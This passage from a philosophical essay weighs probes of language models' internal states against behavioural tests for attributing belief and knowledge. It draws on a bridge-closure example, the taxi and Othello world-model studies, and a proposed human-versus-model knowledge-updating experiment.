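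Friedman and Duede's main example is the difference between believing something and accepting it for practical purposes. A driver with an urgent delivery may plan as if the bridge were closed because he can't risk a delay, even though he doubts that it is closed. On a quiet day he would try the bridge. On the urgent trip, he plans the same way as a driver who believes the bridge is closed, and a probe fitted to that trip might find the same state in both drivers. To tell them apart, we have to vary the stakes and the evidence and see what changes. Friedman and Duede conclude that researchers should start with careful studies of behaviour across many contexts and use tools that examine a system's internals alongside them.

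This is a good objection to relying on probes alone, and it qualifies Goldstein and Levinstein's hope that complete access to a language model's inner states will make up for thin behavioural evidence. But it doesn't show that behaviour is enough. Nobody had worked out from the taxi model's outputs that it had a good map but repeatedly failed to track its position. Researchers found this by altering its inner activity and then observing its turns. The strongest evidence in both the taxi and Othello studies comes from combining internal interventions with behavioural tests in this way.

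An experimenter can't add a new position to a person's brain activity in this way, but she can tell a person and a language model that the bridge has closed. She can then ask each about routes, delivery times and which shops will lose customers, without mentioning the bridge again. The answers that change, and the ones that wrongly stay the same, indicate which pieces of knowledge share a source, much as Evans's patterns of learning and loss do for the composer and the lister. For a fair comparison, she would have to choose a town that neither has read about and give both the same chance to learn about it.
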